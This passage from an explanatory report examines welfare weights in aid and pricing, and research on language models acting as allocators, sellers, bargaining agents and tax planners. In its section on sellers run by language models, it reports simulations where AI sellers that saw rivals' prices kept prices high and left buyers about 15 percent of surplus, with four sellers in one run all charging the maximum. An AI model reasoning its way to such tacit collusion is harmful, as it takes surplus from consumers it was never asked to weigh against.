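Income weights reward people for underreporting their income. At an aversion of 1.4, someone who reports half their true income multiplies their weight by 2.64. Agencies therefore have to verify what people report. Liu and colleagues describe how Dibao officials check records, visit homes, interview neighbors and publish their findings before they approve an application. GiveDirectly's check for thatched roofs was much cheaper but revealed much less about a household. Verification also can't stop people from actually earning less in order to qualify, a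 possibility that *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) raises about eligibility rules.

Models trained on honest answers may become less accurate when an agency starts to use them. In the Kenyan trial, eligibility for money depended on a family's roof, so families had little reason to lie about household size or how many meals they had eaten the day before. Both answers helped predict gains. If an agency used them to choose recipients, families could overstate their household size or misreport meals.

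Voting systems that collect ratings encourage people to exaggerate. A member of the buyers' cooperative whose honest ratings are 6 for a student discount and 5 for a uniform price can report 10 and 0 instead. Rankings prevent this, but they don't record how strongly people feel.

### What happens when the inputs are wrong

The table shows profit and consumer surplus in the ten-buyer market if a system's estimates of willingness to pay are all 10 percent too high or all 10 percent too low. Each cell gives profit first.

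| Pricing rule | Correct estimates | 10% too high | 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect price discrimination | 20 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 18 and 2 |
| Equal split of each gain | 10 and 10 | 11 and 9 | 9 and 11 |
| Discounts only, never above the present price of 2 | 17 and 3 | 14 and 3 | 15.90 and 4.10 |
| One price equal to the cost of zero | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 | 0 and 20 |

Under perfect price discrimination, if every price is slightly too high, nobody buys and the whole surplus of 20 disappears. Under an equal split, the same error only moves 1 from buyers to the seller. With discounts only, the three buyers willing to pay the least go without, as they do now, and nobody else loses anything.

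Mistakes about income affect distribution more than the total. Suppose the seller's owners earn twice as much as the top buyers, but the system estimates their incomes to be equal. With an aversion of 1.4, it will wrongly rank perfect discrimination above the uniform price of 2. Switching to perfect discrimination raises the total from 17 to 20 but lowers the weighted total by 0.73, measured in dollars to the top buyers. Voting rules don't use these estimates, so they fail for other reasons, such as when the respondents don't represent the people the decision affects.

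At worst, an aid system's predictions of who will gain most contain no information, and choosing by predicted gain amounts to a lottery. In Kenya, a lottery would have raised consumption by the overall average of $310 per household, which is more than the $247 gained by the most deprived half. An agency that counts every dollar equally would therefore do better with useless predictions than by choosing the most deprived. With an aversion of 1.4, the $247 is worth as much as $415 to an average household. An agency that uses those weights should choose by need until its predictions of gains have proved accurate for new households.

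## What AI systems do when they allocate, bargain or set taxes

An agency that decides to allocate aid by need still has to get its software to do so. This is harder with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, because its developer usually doesn't specify how much one person's gain counts against another's. Preference training combines many people's judgments without stating this trade-off, so researchers can infer it only from the model's behavior. They have therefore had language models divide work and goods, set prices, bargain and design taxes, mostly in simulations.

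### Dividing work and goods

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models as allocators. In each of 63 simulations, the allocator hands out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller AI models of differing ability. A question stands for paid work, so a recipient's welfare is the number of questions it gets. If it answers wrongly, the allocator can give the question to another recipient. The score is

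(1 − Gini) × (correct answers / cost of producing them).

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of questions and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Output per unit of cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
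| Rule: choose among those with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models scored below the first two rules, and 15 scored below random choice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were near the top of a popular chatbot ranking at the time, came last.

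Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favor total output over equality. GPT-5, o3 and the two Gemini models produced the most unequal allocations. GPT-5 got 14 percent more output per unit of cost than the rule that always chose whoever had been given the fewest questions, but its allocation was less than half as equal. A system designed only to maximize output should have done much better, since the rule based on past returns got nearly three times GPT-5's output.

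A better explanation is that many models allocated badly. Each recipient started with a public rating of its general ability, and the models near the top of the chatbot ranking relied more on these ratings than on how well recipients performed. The allocators also had only the latest three rounds of the conversation in context, which may have made it harder to learn from results.

Small changes to the instructions changed the allocations substantially. When DeepSeek-V3 had to explain each choice in a single sentence, the equality of its allocations fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its output rose. Shi and colleagues also tried four kinds of persuasion on ten of the models. Threatening to penalize inequality and promising to reward equal allocations each raised equality by 0.08 on average. Presenting fairness as one of the model's own values raised it by only 0.02. The threat had the largest effect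 on Claude Sonnet 4, raising its equality from 0.49 to 0.72 and reducing its output per unit of cost by about a quarter.

Language models look more egalitarian in other tests. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave 11 models dilemmas about patients with rare diseases, whose options reflected different principles of medical ethics. Justice had the highest win rate in every model, from 57 percent for Qwen3-14B to 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The models mostly interpreted justice as equal shares, and less often as priority for those in greater need. So an agency that wants to help the sickest patients first can't assume a model that favors "justice" will do so.

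Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, made the model one of the recipients. In a typical question, the model plays one of four pirates dividing ten items. The items are worth $236 in total to its character, who gets $73 worth. The question is either whether this share is acceptable or whether to swap with another pirate. The share meets a standard called proportionality because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, or $59. A stricter standard, envy-freeness, requires that nobody prefer another person's share to their own.

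The researchers compared the models' answers with those 150 people gave to the same questions. The models were much more likely than people to call an envy-free division fair, and they were stricter about divisions that met only weaker standards. They were also far more willing to make swaps that helped both sides. But people sometimes accepted a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off, while the models almost never did. Refusing such swaps is probably right for a buyer's agent, but it would be a serious flaw in a system that speaks for a whole group.

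The models' answers matched those of individual people only 55 to 67 percent of the time, and larger models did no better than small ones. Training two models on the human answers mainly taught them to give the most common answer. The wording of the question also mattered. The models whose reasoning the researchers analyzed mostly considered their own payoff when they saw everyone's share and had to decide whether to swap, but they reasoned about proportionality or envy when asked whether their share was acceptable.

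In these experiments, the same system can look utilitarian, egalitarian or selfish, depending on its role and how the question is asked. The results therefore don't show that the models have a stable welfare function.

### Sellers and buyers run by language models

A pricing system in a market directly affects how much surplus buyers and sellers each keep. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Total surplus in this market is fixed, so the price determines only how buyers and sellers divide it.

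| How two sellers set prices | Buyers' share of surplus | Sellers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Both use language models that see the full price history, including the rival's prices | 15% | 85% |
| One uses a language model that sees a summary of its own results, and the other uses a standard learning algorithm | 72–84% | 16–28% |
| Both use language models that see a summary of their own results | 95% | 5% |

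The difference depends on the experimental setup as well as the language model. Sellers in the first row choose a new price every round, while those in the last row assign probabilities to a range of prices and revise them only every 25 or 50 rounds. Bichler and colleagues changed features of the setup one at a time in a second market, where the sellers' products differ. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. Changing the form of the answer made little difference. Models that saw the full history often reasoned that undercutting the rival today would lead to lower prices later.

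High prices also drive some buyers away in this second market. When sellers saw everything, they destroyed 12.9 percent of the surplus that ordinary competition would have produced, compared with 0.8 percent when they used the last row's method with the 50-round interval. A system that maximizes total surplus would therefore have a reason to avoid high prices here, but not in the market where the total is fixed.

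Adding more sellers doesn't necessarily lower prices. In one run with four language-model sellers, all four ended up charging the highest price allowed. In runs that mixed two kinds of language-model seller, three competitors ended at or near the competitive price. Each result comes from a single run, so these results show that both outcomes are possible but not how often they occur.

Buyers can use AI too. In *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, Ning (2026) had a small language model choose between two subscription plans with complicated fees. Each seller could choose one of three markups and one of three descriptions of its fees, some harder to follow than others. Ning first measured how often the AI buyer chose the best option across all combinations, then calculated which prices and descriptions profit-seeking sellers would choose in response. The last three columns give the results in the simulation's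 units of money.

| AI buyer | Chooses the best option | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 33% | −31.0 | 89.8 | 58.8 |
| Longer reasoning | 58% | −1.1 | 53.3 | 52.2 |
| Writes formulas for a calculator | 84% | 32.9 | 49.4 | 82.3 |
| Receives the correct total cost of each plan | 69% | 53.1 | 34.9 | 88.0 |

The buyer with the calculator makes fewer mistakes than the buyer that receives the correct totals, but its user keeps only 40 percent of total surplus, compared with 60 percent. With the calculator, each seller does best by adding a markup of 4 a month and reordering its description. With correct totals, neither seller charges a markup.

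Even with the calculator, the model sometimes did the arithmetic correctly and still got the wrong answer. In one case, its formulas left out part of the fees, so it calculated the two plans' costs as 129 and 162 instead of 166.80 and 288. It chose the second plan, which left its user a surplus of 60, when the first would have left 121.20.

Correct totals raise consumer surplus by about 20, of which 14.5 comes out of profit and the rest is new surplus. That gain is uncertain, because when Ning recalculated the sellers' choices on resampled sets of plans, the change in consumer surplus ranged from a loss of 13 to a gain of 34.

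The first two rows make total surplus look like a poor objective. A designer who maximized it would choose the buyer that reasons briefly, because the total is higher (58.8 versus 52.2), even though its user loses 31 on average. Few people would want a shopping agent designed to lose their money because the sellers gain more. The designer would switch to longer reasoning only if a buyer's dollar counted at least 1.22 times as much as a seller's.

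Shopping assistants may also hurt some users even when they rank products perfectly. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) present a theoretical model in which a platform lists two of three products. Suppose it lists a high-quality product and a cheap one, and a shopper picks the high-quality one. An assistant then replaces the cheap product with a medium-quality one from another site. The best product for this shopper is still listed, and may even cost less than before. But its higher price stands out more next to a close substitute, so the shopper may switch and lose more in quality than they save in price.

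Total consumer surplus can rise at the same time, so a platform that reported only the total would miss these losses. An agent that chose the product itself would avoid the mistake, but it can lead sellers to raise prices. Guo and colleagues find that the AI design the platform prefers can leave both the platform and its customers worse off than with no AI. Their model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how common it is.

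### When agents bargain for people

The clearest experiment with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude agents trade their belongings. The agents interviewed the employees, then negotiated for a week with no human involvement. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

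Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market without telling participants how they differed. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Each gap was 12 or 13 percent of the average price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

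People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Unlike the better prices, these extra deals may have increased total surplus, though they may only have displaced other people's deals.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Customers may not complain about a weak agent, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to check how the gains were divided. The participants were volunteers from one company trading with colleagues, and the size of the gap between the two models' results may differ in other markets.

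Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a supplier who didn't. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the available surplus before losses from delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and losses from delay equaled 21 to 34 percent of the possible surplus.

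Stronger models created more surplus and agreed to fewer loss-making contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of cases, while the strongest accepted none. How the surplus was split depended more on which company had made the model than on how strong the model was. When a model negotiated against a copy of itself, the buyer kept on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's strongest model kept 27 percent when it sold to other companies' models. Among models from the same company, though, stronger ones tended to get better terms, as in Project Deal.

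The agents' instructions mattered even more. Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose from delay, and these settings accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their design could explain. This supports the worry that people will choose stubborn delegates, since an owner can tell an agent to be more patient than the owner is. In Project Deal, by contrast, asking for aggressive bargaining had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by people who asked for it. Instructions may matter more when they change how an agent values time than when they change its tone.

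Knowing what the other side wants may help a bargaining agent less than expected. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents their opponent's preferences. The agents understood them but didn't reliably get better deals, and the outcome depended largely on the opening offers. A seller's agent with detailed data about a customer might therefore still fail to capture the customer's surplus by haggling. This protects the customer only weakly, because the seller can use the same data to set a fixed price.

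### Unequal agents and mediators

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) use the title term for the differences in power and opportunity that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents. Some people have no agent, some have a worse one, and some can afford only one while a large company runs thousands. These disadvantages can compound, and even people with identical agents may get different results if some are better at using them.

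Agents could also reduce inequality. Someone who can't afford a lawyer or spend hours comparing prices may gain more from a decent agent than a rich person who already pays for such help. The effect depends on whether a cheap agent is good enough. Neither bargaining study recorded people's incomes. If Haiku's users had been richer than Opus's, the price gap in Project Deal would have reduced inequality among the participants.

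*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Matching similar agents would have removed the price gap between Opus and Haiku, but it would have split the market and left each person with fewer possible trades. Matching also wouldn't stop weak agents from accepting contracts that lose money, though a simple automatic check of each contract could.

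Shahidi and colleagues note that each person can rationally adopt an agent even if everyone's choices together produce a poor outcome. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator should influence which agents people deploy, before any bargaining starts. The mediator could be the platform where the agents meet. It could ban some agents, subsidize others or recommend particular pairs.

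In one example, two parties each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that shifts bargaining power in its favor. Without a mediator, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. If a mediator bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest possible, but the second party loses 0.05. If both used strong models without the tool, they would get 3.91 and 4.23, so both would be better off than without the mediator, but the total would be only 8.14. Like any other designer, a mediator therefore has to choose whether to maximize the total or consider how it is distributed.

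A mediator can sometimes make an outcome fairer without reducing the total surplus. Suppose two parties must use the same communication format, and one format gives them 5 and 3 while the other gives them 3 and 5. If the mediator tosses a coin to choose a format and recommends it to both, neither gains by ignoring the advice. Each gets 4 on average, and the total is always 8.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also applied their method to recorded results from bargaining between 13 language models. Restricting both sides to a set of Google's Gemini models raised the sum of the two sides' gains by about 11 percent. Recommending pairs of models, with vouchers for following the advice, raised it by about 30 percent, though the vouchers would cost about a third of that increase. These calculations maximize the sum, but the same method could maximize the product of the gains or penalize inequality.

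The proposal relies heavily on a trustworthy mediator. A platform that sells its own models has an incentive to conclude that everyone should use them. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off, which would limit the harm from a biased mediator but also protect whoever has the advantage now.

### From tax simulators to language-model planners

Researchers had AI systems design economic policy before language models could do it. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained simulated workers to gather materials, trade and build houses for income. They also trained a planner to set income tax rates to maximize equality times productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality is one minus a Gini coefficient adjusted for the number of workers. The planner's taxes scored 16 percent higher on this objective than a standard formula by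 Saez, although some workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

Equality times productivity implicitly gives much more weight to poorer workers' incomes. Divided by the number of workers, it equals the average of the lower income in each pair of workers. Incomes of 10, 20 and 60 therefore score (10 + 10 + 20)/3 = 13.3. Incomes of 20, 20 and 30 score 20, although their total is 70 instead of 90. With four workers on different incomes, an extra dollar for the poorest counts three times as much as one for the second richest. An extra dollar for the richest adds nothing, because the richest worker never has the lower income in a pair.

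Koster, Balaguer and colleagues let people's votes determine the objective in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Groups of four players with unequal funds chose how much to put into a shared investment, and a rule decided how to divide the proceeds. The researchers trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes. The resulting rule reduced the initial inequality, paid players according to the share of their own funds they contributed, and gave little to free riders. Real players preferred it to several standard alternatives, including equal shares and returns in proportion to the amount contributed.

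Voters favored a rule based on effort as well as need, unlike total surplus or income weights. But a majority chose it, so it could still have been bad for a minority.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues used language models to simulate both workers and a tax planner. Up to 100 workers, with personas based on US census data, decided how much to work. The planner proposed tax rates for the US federal income brackets and revised them after seeing the results. Its taxes produced higher total welfare than the Saez formula, and welfare rose further when the workers could vote periodically.

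Using a language model saves the researcher from writing a formula for each worker's behavior, but makes the results harder to trust. The best tax rate depends on how much less people work when taxes rise. In this simulation, that response comes from the language model's predictions of what a person with a given income and background would do. A government would need to check those predictions against data on real workers before using the tax rates.

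Unlike these systems, the five experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) let people choose directly what an AI should maximize. The 2,508 participants had unequal positions in their groups, and chose whether an AI assistant would maximize the group's total or help whoever was worst off. Some chose without knowing their own position, a condition that Rawls called the veil of ignorance. They chose to help the worst off more often than participants who knew their position, and were more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

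Harsanyi thought that rational people in this situation would choose the highest average welfare. Participants' attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain their choices, though a cautious person might prefer to help the worst off in case they turn out to be one of them. Participants more often mentioned fairness. This is fairly good evidence that many people want an AI system to give priority to the worst off in a small group. It doesn't show how much total output they would give up for this, or whether they would feel the same about a shop's prices.

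### What developers tell their models

The documents developers publish on how their models should behave set no such priority. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should help the people it works for while weighing possible harm to others. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing that side's interests. An agent that sells a broken bike for $65 instead of $38 meets this standard if it is honest with the buyer.

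Under the constitution, a business may also limit what Claude does for its customers, but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. This would rule out deceiving a shopper in ways that cause harm. It is less clear whether the rule forbids charging the shopper the most they would pay, since they would be no worse off than if they hadn't bought. The document lists fairness and the protection of vulnerable groups among many values to weigh, but assigns no weights.

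The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec limits models to goals that follow from their instructions and from the document itself. For example, a model may not treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal in its own right. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't maximize total surplus or redistribute income unless asked.

In Korinek and Balwit's terms, both documents mainly prescribe direct alignment, with limits on the harm a model may do to others. This seems sensible for an assistant, because few people would hire an agent that gave away their money whenever it judged the other side poorer. But it means that the business or agency writing the instructions chooses the objective of a pricing or allocation system.

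### From simulation to deployment

A simulation can disprove a general claim. The simulated market where buyers kept 15 percent of the surplus is a counterexample to the claim that competition between AI sellers always brings prices down to cost. Simulations can also show that a design choice matters. Hiding a rival's price changed the outcome even though the model stayed the same.

The size of these effects is much less likely to carry over. The 15 percent figure depends on the customers' demand, the range of prices and what each side knew, all of which the researchers chose. The ZipRecruiter and taxi studies did use real customers' choices. Rankings of models are even less likely to last, because the next version of Qwen may bargain differently. Most of the experiments also don't include the incomes of the people an agent would represent, so they can't show whether a change in the split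 would help the poor.

An operator should therefore test the exact system it plans to use, including the instructions, the data the model sees and how often it acts. The test should phrase the same decision in several ways and report each side's surplus as well as the total. If the allocation shifts as much as DeepSeek-V3's did when that model had to answer in one sentence, the operator shouldn't let the model decide who gets what. A rule that fits in one sentence outscored all 20 models on the leaderboard, so the operator can put the welfare function in ordinary code that anyone can inspect and use the language model to read applications and estimate needs.
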